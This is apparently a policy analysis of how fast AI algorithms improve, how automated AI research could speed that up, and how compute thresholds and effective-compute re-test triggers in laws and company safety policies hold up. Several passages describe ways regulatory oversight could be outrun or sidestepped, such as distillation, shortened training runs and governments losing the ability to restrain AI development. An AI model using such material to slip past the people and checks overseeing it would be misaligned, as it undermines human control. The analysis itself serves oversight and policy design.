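Switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352 when the result is extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's figure for a large training run in 2023. Training smaller models on more data for the same compute cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also depends on scale. The other improvements included in the study contribute a factor of 2.6. Together, these changes reduce the compute needed by about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale.

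The 2023 figure is a very long extrapolation, almost five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the formula 6 × P × D. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would fall to 485× or rise to 35,860×. The annual rate is much more certain than the total, because over eleven years this range works out to only 1.8× to 2.6× a year.

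Two other papers give evidence for the pattern. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports experiments on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Three improvements that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by about 3.5×, while the literature credits the transformer with reductions of 10× to 50× in large runs. A follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach), estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6× a year when model size and data stay fixed.

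### Why the figures differ

The largest difference is between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress, which Scher measured, is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods let the leading developers surpass all existing models with a given amount of compute. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is closer to frontier progress.

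Matching an existing capability is usually easier than reaching it first. Later developers know that the capability is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which was distilled from a larger language model and kept 97% of that model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Distillation is much less useful for advancing the frontier. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can put its abilities into a smaller model, but it does not provide a way to train a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

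For that reason, Ho and colleagues (2025) left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them because existing models will in practice help to train later ones. Scher's choice is right for an entry threshold. The European count leaves out the compute used to train the parent model, so distillation helps a model stay under the threshold.

The estimates also differ in whether they include improvements made after pre-training. The 3× baseline excludes them by design. Later estimates include some, since benchmark scores reflect the finished model, but the compute figures behind Scher's estimate mostly cover pre-training alone. Scher thinks the omitted compute is below 10% for nearly all the models. Where it is larger, as with reasoning models that get a lot of reinforcement learning, some of the gain attributed to better algorithms came from additional compute. All three laws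 count the compute used in that later training, so the compute needed, as the laws define it, would fall more slowly than 16× a year.

Reasoning models can need less training compute to reach a given test score, but they do more computation each time they answer. Work cited by Epoch AI puts the training saving from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. None of the rates above subtracts the extra computation of running them. This extra computation matters for commercial use at scale, but it may hardly matter to someone who wants to use a model once to do great damage.

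Ho and colleagues (2024) say they cannot distinguish the effect of better data from that of algorithms that learn more from the same data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the measured gain comes from better data, and that some of it comes from training models on what people test. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 would still beat the much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. That skill has little practical value, but if the guess is right, the newer model scores higher partly because it uses its capacity differently. A regulator worried about a skill that developers don't train for should therefore expect slower progress on it than the benchmarks suggest.

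The choice of benchmark also affects the estimates. Scher's index heavily weights recent tests, including tests of software tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. This makes older models look worse and progress look faster. Developers may also tune newer models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. None of the estimates uses a test of a dangerous capability, so they measure how fast the compute needed for general ability falls. The compute needed for help with building a biological weapon, for example, could fall faster or slower.

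The most useful single figure from 2026 is Ho's, in the essay for Epoch AI. Ho weighed these studies, tried to account for all training compute, including post-training, and arrived at a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho adds that the guess might change from one day to the next. Barnett's range of 3× to 60× draws on this essay and two other sources. Its low end describes pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and its high end describes catching up from 2023 to 2025, so the range is not a margin of error around one quantity.

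*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree more closely, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The first is the 2024 scaling-law result, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from a study of the prices that companies charge for running models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the third tracks the price of running a model rather than the compute needed to train it, so the three don't all measure the same rate.

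### What scale dependence means for a threshold

Current compute thresholds are too high for scale dependence to protect them much. It would protect them if better algorithms did little for runs below them, as in the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. But on the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a run with a tenth of the compute still gets about half of the saving, so a developer training just below 10²⁵ FLOP would lose almost nothing compared with one just above it. Only far smaller runs lose most of the benefit. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single modern chip can do in minutes, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20×.

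This assumes that the pattern from tiny models holds at 10²⁵ FLOP, which nobody has shown. Some gains do not depend on scale. Josephson warns that these gains make compute thresholds harder to define, because capabilities could improve significantly at compute levels that regulators had not expected to matter.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on which baseline algorithm is used. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, with no new inventions after the first model. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. Compared with ordinary dense transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Both calculations are correct.

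Estimates used to judge a threshold should compare new methods with those developers were using when lawmakers chose the number. Developers had switched to transformers long before any of the current thresholds existed, so lawmakers' idea of what 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP could do already included most of the gain from that switch. A rate measured from 2012 counts that gain again and may make the threshold look weaker than it is. This is less of a problem for estimates based on models from 2023 onwards. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by old methods benefiting from scale.

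Small tests are unreliable for the same reason. Someone who had compared transformers with LSTMs only in tiny runs would have measured a compute saving of about 8×, when the saving in larger runs is in the hundreds. Overestimating gains from small tests is also common. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, says that many ideas "look good at small scale" and then disappoint in large runs. If a developer reports that its methods have become twice as efficient, a regulator should ask how much compute the test runs used and whether the gain grew or shrank with larger runs.

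### Which estimate answers which question

| Question for the regulator | What to measure | Best available estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon can other developers reach an existing capability below the entry threshold? | Catch-up progress, including distillation and post-training | Scher: median 16× a year; overall view 20× (2× to 200×) | Few models at each level; tests favour newer models |
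| How soon could a capability that no model yet has appear below the threshold? | Frontier progress | Ho and colleagues (2025): 6× a year (1× to 50×); Ho for Epoch AI: 10× (2× to 50×) | The 6× relies on twelve models; the 10× is a judgement |
| How much can a covered developer's models improve if training compute stays the same? | Capability gained each year at fixed compute | Ho and colleagues (2025): about 0.3 points a year (0.1 to 0.5) on their scale | An average across developers |
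| How much do better methods help someone with very little compute? | Progress in small runs | Gundlach and colleagues: about 20× in a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Pre-training only; data barely covered |

The third row implies that a developer that never increased its training compute would still improve in two years by about as much as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is 0.56 points on that scale. A re-test trigger based on raw compute would miss all of this improvement.

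The 3× figure measures how fast pre-training became more efficient before 2024, which is a narrower quantity than any in the table. It is a reasonable check on claims about pre-training, but a regulator who used it to predict when an entry threshold will fail would leave out post-training and distillation, two of the easiest ways to get a capable model under the threshold.

The appropriate rate for an entry threshold also changes once a developer has trained the first model with a dangerous capability. Until then, the compute needed for that capability falls at the frontier rate, perhaps 6× to 10× a year. Afterward, the catch-up rate applies, because others can copy the developer's methods and perhaps learn from the model's output. A regulator that learns of the first such model should therefore shorten its estimate of how long the threshold will hold.

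## Estimating how long a threshold holds when AI does the research

With a safety margin and a rate of algorithmic progress, a regulator can estimate when a threshold will stop catching a given capability. If the margin is m, and the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold holds for

T = ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years

If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a dangerous capability would need 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, m is 10. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, developers can train a model with that capability below the threshold after about 2.1 years. If it falls 6× a year, this takes 1.3 years, and if it falls 60× a year, less than seven months.

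Lowering the threshold tenfold raises the margin from 10 to 100 and covers many more models, but it only doubles how long the threshold holds.

Automated research changes the pace. If AI systems make algorithmic progress k times as fast, each year brings what used to take k years. The compute needed then falls by g^k a year, and the threshold holds for T ÷ k. Starting from 3× a year, k = 2 means 9× a year and k = 4 means 81×. For a tenfold margin, the times are:

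| Yearly fall in compute needed, before any speed-up | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 3 months | under 2 months |

An annual review is too slow for most of the cases in this table. Even at 3× a year with k = 2, the review would come only a few weeks before the threshold failed, so the new threshold would have to take effect almost immediately.

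The formula also gives the margin that a threshold needs to last t years:

m = g^(k × t)

Suppose a regulator reviews the threshold every year and needs another six months to change it, so t is 1.5. At 3× a year, the margin must be about 5 without automation, 27 with k = 2 and 729 with k = 4. At 10× a year with k = 4, it must be a million. The threshold for a capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would then be 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single modern chip can do in two or three days. A trigger that low would cover almost everyone who trains a language model.

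If the regulator overestimates the margin threefold, the threshold fails a year earlier than expected when algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and about six months earlier when it improves 10× a year.

The calculation assumes that k stays constant, but k could rise from month to month if AI systems improve the AI systems that do the research, or fall if good ideas run out. In either case, the threshold fails once the product of the successive gains reaches m.

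### The feedback model

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. But ideas also get harder to find because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and this slows the feedback.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy example to compare growth in the number of AI researchers with growth in the research needed to double AI efficiency. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI systems are twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the next one needs three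 papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling needs three times as many papers, the next one needs six papers and takes three months, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

The general version is a standard equation from the economics of growth, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes as

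dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, R the research effort and δ a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when people or AI systems working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If humans do the research, R does not depend on A, so growth slows down unless developers keep hiring. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed set of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number that can run, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

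r = λ ÷ β > 1

This r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It differs from the annual rate called r in the previous section. Forethought calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion and the slowing case a fizzle.

Researchers can estimate r from the period when humans did the research, by comparing how fast efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. Forethought quotes Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. From these and other cases, Forethought takes a range of about 1 to 4. However, the number of researchers is a rough measure of effort, and none of these fields is the training of frontier language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews similar estimates and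 concludes that accelerating growth is plausible but the evidence is inconclusive.

Forethought's examples begin when AI systems can do all the research, and assume that the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. With r = 3, each takes 63% as long as the last. If every doubling of software also halves the training compute needed for a given capability, a threshold would last as follows from that moment:

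| Safety margin left | r = 0.7 (slowing) | r = 1 (steady) | r = 3 (accelerating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 100 | 18 months | 7 months | under 3 months |
| 1,000 | 4.5 years | 10 months | under 3 months |

With a tenfold margin, the threshold fails within half a year even if progress is slowing down. When the margin is this small, the initial jump in the pace of research matters more than whether r is above or below 1, which is what most of the debate is about. That question makes a big difference only for much larger margins.

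These times are rough. Forethought chose the one-month doubling time for illustration, and its estimate for 2025 was about six months. It also counts anything that raises AI systems' research output as a gain in software, and some of those gains would not reduce training compute. The examples ignore duplicated work, and including it would bring both the slowing and the accelerating case closer to steady growth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes duplicated work and the distance between current software and its eventual limits. As software approaches those limits, r must fall, so even an explosion would eventually end.

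### Why cheaper AI researchers may not be enough

The simple model treats research effort as a single quantity, so a large enough number of weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from efficiency, the amount of research they produce per unit of compute on those tasks. With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates only if both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, while improving capability alone means that an AI workforce of the same size has to cover more tasks.

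Each condition is a ratio that must exceed 1. For the efficiency condition, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. In recent years, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Using natural logarithms, the ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would take. Tadepalli uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Tadepalli then removes the part of the growth that came from more training compute, which gives a capability ratio of 3.45.

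Both ratios are above 1, but lowering the first by about 6% would end the acceleration. Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are judgements based on weak data. A more useful finding is that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs together.

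That rate mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model. Tadepalli's main source uses the prices of open models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on science questions fell 3.2× a year (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×). A compute threshold, however, counts the compute used in training. When models need less compute to run, a developer can run more AI researchers, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls only if those researchers find better training methods. Finding better methods usually requires experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out.

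### Whether experiments hold research back

The main reason to doubt a rapid speed-up is that ideas need testing. AI systems might propose thousands of changes to a training method every day, but finding out which ones work requires training models on a limited number of chips.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on AI companies' research compute and wages, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a developer with many more AI researchers could make do with the chips it has. Their second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and finds that labour and compute are needed in nearly fixed proportions, so more researchers achieve little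 without more chips. Neither result is firm, because Whitfill and Wu had limited data.

An intermediate case shows what is at stake. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a formula in which compute has a weight of two thirds:

research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

With compute fixed, eight times the labour only doubles research effort. This cuts r, the returns to research, to a third of its value. Tadepalli lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models as 1.89, so r would fall to 0.63 and progress would slow. Forethought accepts part of the objection and lowers its range for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed.

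*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* has the best data on how much compute experiments have used. In it, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute of the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments behind the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without a large training run. Researchers limited to the training compute of GPT-2 or to eight NVIDIA H100 chips could have developed about half of the 36.

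These figures weaken the objection, but they cover only published experiments, so they omit failed attempts. They also often omit the later work of checking that an innovation still helps in large models. The innovations come from models whose developers publish their methods, and the largest developers may need bigger experiments. Barnett therefore describes the totals as a lower bound on the compute that researchers actually used, though more careful researchers might have needed less.

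The compute used in experiments has also grown, by about 2.5× a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100 chips running at half their rated speed could do that in a little over three weeks, which a leading developer could easily manage once. With 10²⁶ FLOP set aside for experiments, it could produce a hundred such innovations, or fewer if some experiments failed. A workforce of millions of AI researchers could easily have more ideas than that.

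Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments on models of that capability. This argument works if the important experiments can use models of a fixed capability, but it is weaker if researchers must test each idea near the scale of the newest models, because those runs keep growing.

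The scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found supports both sides. Small tests can badly understate the benefit of a new method, but they detected this pattern by training a series of small models. An AI doing research could do the same, choosing ideas by how their benefit changes across a series of small runs. The extrapolation would often be wrong, and a developer would still want to confirm the best candidates at large scale, but it could test far fewer ideas at that scale.

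The size of k in the duration formula is disputed. If labour and compute are needed in fixed proportions, k stays near 1 however many AI researchers there are. With Ho and Whitfill's weights and no duplicated work, ten times the research labour gives k = 2.2, and a hundred times gives k = 4.6. If labour can fully replace compute, k could be much higher. At a baseline rate of 3× a year, a tenfold margin would last between five and six months with k = 4.6, or somewhat longer once ideas became harder to find. The threshold would then fail even though r is below 1 and no explosion occurs.

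A hundredfold increase in research labour is plausible if AI systems can do all the research. Forethought estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would rise to many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do all the research might be slow. If a system needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

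*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds other possible shortages. Human labour limits progress while AI systems can do only part of the research. Developers also need chips to run the AI researchers and to train the resulting models, and a chip used for one purpose is not available for the others. Tadepalli's model and the calculations above ignore this competition for chips, so both probably overstate the speed-up.

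### What developers have measured so far

Anthropic has published several measurements of how much its Claude models help with research, but none of them is a direct measurement of k.

In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small language model. The speed-up rose from about 3× for an earlier model to about 52× for a later one. The test measures running time, but a threshold counts operations, so doing the same operations 52 times faster would not reduce training compute. The speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code is, and developers have already spent years tuning the code for their largest models. Faster code can still help research, because the same chips can run more experiments in a day.

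Anthropic's index of automated research covers much more of the work. Tadepalli writes that Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute divided the company's model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one. By Anthropic's account, the share of this work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic had its own models make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks changed category.

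Even taken at face value, 26% of the work does not mean 26% faster algorithmic progress. Tadepalli's model gives an upper limit on the speed-up, which applies when AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited. If a is the automated share and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, the limit is

research effort ÷ effort without AI = (1 − a)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

If every task is needed in a fixed amount (σ = 0), automating 26% of the work multiplies research effort by at most 1.35, which is the gain from moving the freed staff to the remaining 74%. With Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, the limit is 2.2.

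| Share of research automated | Limit with σ = 0 | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35× | 2.2× |
| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |

The index is an imperfect measure of a, because Claude's work still takes supervision, which lowers the limit, and Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, which raises it. Still, the calculation suggests that k at Anthropic was probably below about 2 in August 2026 and could increase quickly if the automated share keeps growing. Going from 26% to 50% would raise the limit much more than going from zero to 26% did.

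This is consistent with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, which found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic was assessing its own work, however, and a speed-up of 1.5× would also fit the finding. If progress is 3× a year without the speed-up, k = 1.5 would shorten the life of a threshold with a tenfold margin from 25 months to 17.

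Kirgis and colleagues (2026) also provide some outside evidence on which parts of research remain difficult. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and newer models have come out since. But the pattern fits Tadepalli's account, in which the tasks that still need humans, such as judging whether a result is convincing, limit the gain from automating the rest.

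A regulator writing a rule in late 2026 could reasonably assume that k is now between 1 and 2 for the leading developers, and test whether the rule would still work at k = 4. Planning for k = 1 throughout would mean assuming that the trend in Anthropic's index stops.

### Efficient followers and the entry threshold

An entry threshold is less likely to miss the leading developers' models than the table of durations suggests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* puts the training compute of frontier models in 2025 at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute among notable models has grown about 4× a year. If the largest runs followed that trend, they reached about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, which is 40 times the EU threshold for systemic risk and four times the threshold in California and New York.

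The threshold fails to cover developers who later reach the same capability with too little compute to trigger it. Suppose a leader trains the first model with a dangerous capability on 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 40 times the EU threshold and 4 times the state thresholds. At Scher's median catch-up rate of 16× a year, followers could train a model with the same capability below the state thresholds six months after the leader, and below the EU threshold after 16 months. If automated research doubled the pace of catching up, these times would fall to three and eight months.

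Followers may not benefit as much from automated research as leaders. Leaders can keep their methods and best models to themselves. They also have more chips for running AI researchers and experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress so far has favoured developers with more compute. But followers can use released models to do their own research, on top of the usual advantages of catching up, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that many useful innovations need no more than a small cluster. The speed-up will therefore probably come later and be smaller for followers than for leaders, but followers are unlikely to miss it entirely.

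In this case the regulator gets a warning, because the first dangerous model is above the threshold. If its developer tests it and reports the result, the regulator has some months to lower the threshold or add another trigger before followers catch up. Under the figures above, an annual review would be frequent enough for the EU threshold if the pace of catching up stayed the same, but not for the state thresholds. The warning also depends on the law covering models that developers keep for internal use, and it is uncertain whether EU law does.

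### When lowering the threshold stops working

A regulator can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but only for a limited time. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide they want to. The paper describes 15 ways this could happen, including the spread of untracked chips, the release of dangerous models and continued algorithmic progress. It classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a better method.

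The threshold gets harder to enforce as it is lowered. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has to come down to 10²³ after two years, or after one year if automated research doubles the pace. Eight H100 chips at half their rated speed could complete a 10²³ FLOP training run in about ten months. Supervising runs of that size means finding a very large number of small clusters. Barnett expects that governing AI through compute would be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

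Automated research could bring this about sooner. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few, so anyone with a copy could use it to look for better methods. Restrictions on human researchers would then do much less to slow algorithmic progress, and governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training. Barnett also argues that no one knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early.

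The argument concerns an international ban on large training runs, and it is weaker when applied to a testing rule. One undetected dangerous model could defeat the purpose of a ban, while a testing rule that misses one developer still produces useful information about all the others. Barnett accepts that the paper's measures are less useful to governments that accept lower assurance, such as those that rely on reports from companies. For a testing rule, the practical limit comes earlier and is mostly set by the regulator's workload. Each tenfold cut in the threshold brings in many more small developers, most of whose models are harmless, and at some point the regulator cannot read all the reports.

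### Leading developers and gains at unchanged compute

A re-test trigger based on training compute already misses gains from better methods, and automated research would make those gains much larger. Suppose a leading developer trains a new model every six months on 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods improve 3× a year and k = 4, effective compute rises ninefold from one model to the next and 81-fold in a year, but the trigger requires no new test because training compute has not changed.

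If algorithmic progress ran at four times its usual pace, capability at fixed compute would rise by about 1.2 points in a year on the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. That is about twice the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Fast progress could also give leading developers a reason to use less training compute. One objection to a software intelligence explosion is that training each new model takes months. Forethought replies that more efficient methods allow shorter training runs, so a developer could replace its models more often. If a developer cut a 90-day run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 20 days on the same chips, it would use 8.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fall below the California and New York thresholds. A two-day run would fall below the EU threshold too. Shorter runs would make sense only if better methods arrived so quickly that a long run would be out of date before it finished.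 A regulator would most want new models tested in that situation, but the lower compute count would make the developer appear to be scaling back.

Forethought concludes that tracking capabilities during such a period would take continuous monitoring of companies' research progress and evaluation of the most powerful systems they use internally. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise recommends that policymakers' first priority be finding out how far frontier companies have automated their research. A leading developer already knows how much compute its new methods save and how quickly its staff and AI systems are finding them. A regulator that receives those figures every few months can estimate g and k for that developer directly, instead of inferring them from models released long after the research behind them.

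## Using effective compute to decide when to test again

A developer that knows how much its training methods have improved can build that figure into the re-test trigger. The trigger then depends on effective compute instead of raw training compute:

E = C × A

Here C is the model's training compute, and A is the efficiency of its methods relative to a baseline model. For re-testing, the baseline should be the last model the developer fully tested, which has A = 1. Under a 4x trigger, the developer must run new tests once effective compute, E, reaches four times the baseline's training compute.

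In the earlier example, a developer trains a successor on the same 10²⁶ FLOP with methods four times as efficient. A is then 4 and E is 4 × 10²⁶, so a 4x effective-compute trigger fires, although the raw-compute trigger did not. It would also fire if the developer halved the training compute and used methods eight times as efficient.

The difference adds up over several generations of models. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, frontier models could use about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute and about a million times its effective compute. Over that period, a 4x trigger would require about five rounds of tests if it were based on raw compute and about ten if it were based on effective compute.

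### The intervals that companies chose

Three leading developers wrote this measure into their voluntary safety policies in 2023 and 2024, each with a different interval.

| Policy | Interval in effective compute | Time interval beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x, including during training | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Monthly report to company leaders |
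| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months of accumulated improvements after pre-training |

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes the original commitment to test after every 4x increase, "including if this occurs mid-training". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised tests as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including after a 2x increase in effective compute or an algorithmic breakthrough. The breakthrough clause is useful because staff can act on it before anyone has measured A. Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every 6x increase.

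An interval like this prevents surprises only if the tests give enough warning. Suppose a test can establish that a model would need at least 6x its current effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. A developer that tests again after a 4x increase has a 1.5x margin, while one that waits for 6x has none. Anthropic's first policy called for a 6x buffer of this kind, and *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* describes a buffer of at least 6x in Google DeepMind's policy.

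In a review of the policy's first year, included on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to show a 6x buffer. Anthropic could not predict a buffer with confidence with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale.

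The October 2024 revision replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts. It kept the 4x interval, although a fourfold step is safe only if the dangerous capability is known to be more than fourfold away. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) partly addresses this by letting the official in charge of the policy limit further training to less than the usual 4x if a test shows that a model is just below a dangerous level.

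The same revision lengthened the time interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calls the new wording weaker, because the company promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. A firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would have been better.

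Anthropic had a good reason for keeping a time interval. It measured effective compute on the pre-trained model and had no comparable measure of the gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools, so it used calendar time to account for those.

### How quickly each interval passes

Anthropic's 2025 policy also estimates how fast effective compute grew at the frontier between 2018 and 2024. Training compute grew 4.2x a year, better algorithms contributed another 2.8x, and improvements after pre-training contributed roughly 3x, which Anthropic calls an informal estimate. Together these multiply to about 35x a year, or about 12x without the improvements after pre-training.

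The policy treats a year with two years' worth of this progress, or about 1,000x, as a dramatic acceleration. The three rates give these times between tests:

| Growth in effective compute | 2x interval | 4x interval | 6x interval | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12x a year | 3.3 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months | 3.5x |
| 35x a year | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 5.9x |
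| 1,000x a year | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 3.1 months | 32x |

When effective compute grows 12x a year, Anthropic's 4x interval and its six-month interval lead to tests about equally often. At 1,000x a year, effective compute would grow 32-fold between six-monthly tests, while the 4x interval would trigger a test about every ten weeks. If AI systems take over the research, the main advantage of using effective compute is that tests become more frequent as progress speeds up, without anyone having to forecast the acceleration or rewrite the rule.

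Anthropic wanted a full assessment and the resulting decision to take about a month, which is more than 40% of a ten-week interval between assessments. If a new assessment were required each time effective compute doubled, it would be due almost as soon as the last one ended.

### What the current policies use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a February rewrite of the policy, replaced the 4x interval with Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps that schedule and adds two occasions for an extra analysis. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment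 or automated research than the models it has already analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

The new policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number. Under the old policy, an outsider could ask whether a model had reached 4x, though only Anthropic could answer. Now the company decides both how large the increase is and whether it is large enough.

Anthropic's general reason for the rewrite is that one company cannot keep AI risk low by itself if its competitors carry on without strong safeguards. The policy gives no separate reason for dropping the 4x interval. The difficulty of measuring effective compute may have contributed. Version 2.2 called how to measure it "an open research question" and allowed for replacing effective compute with another metric.

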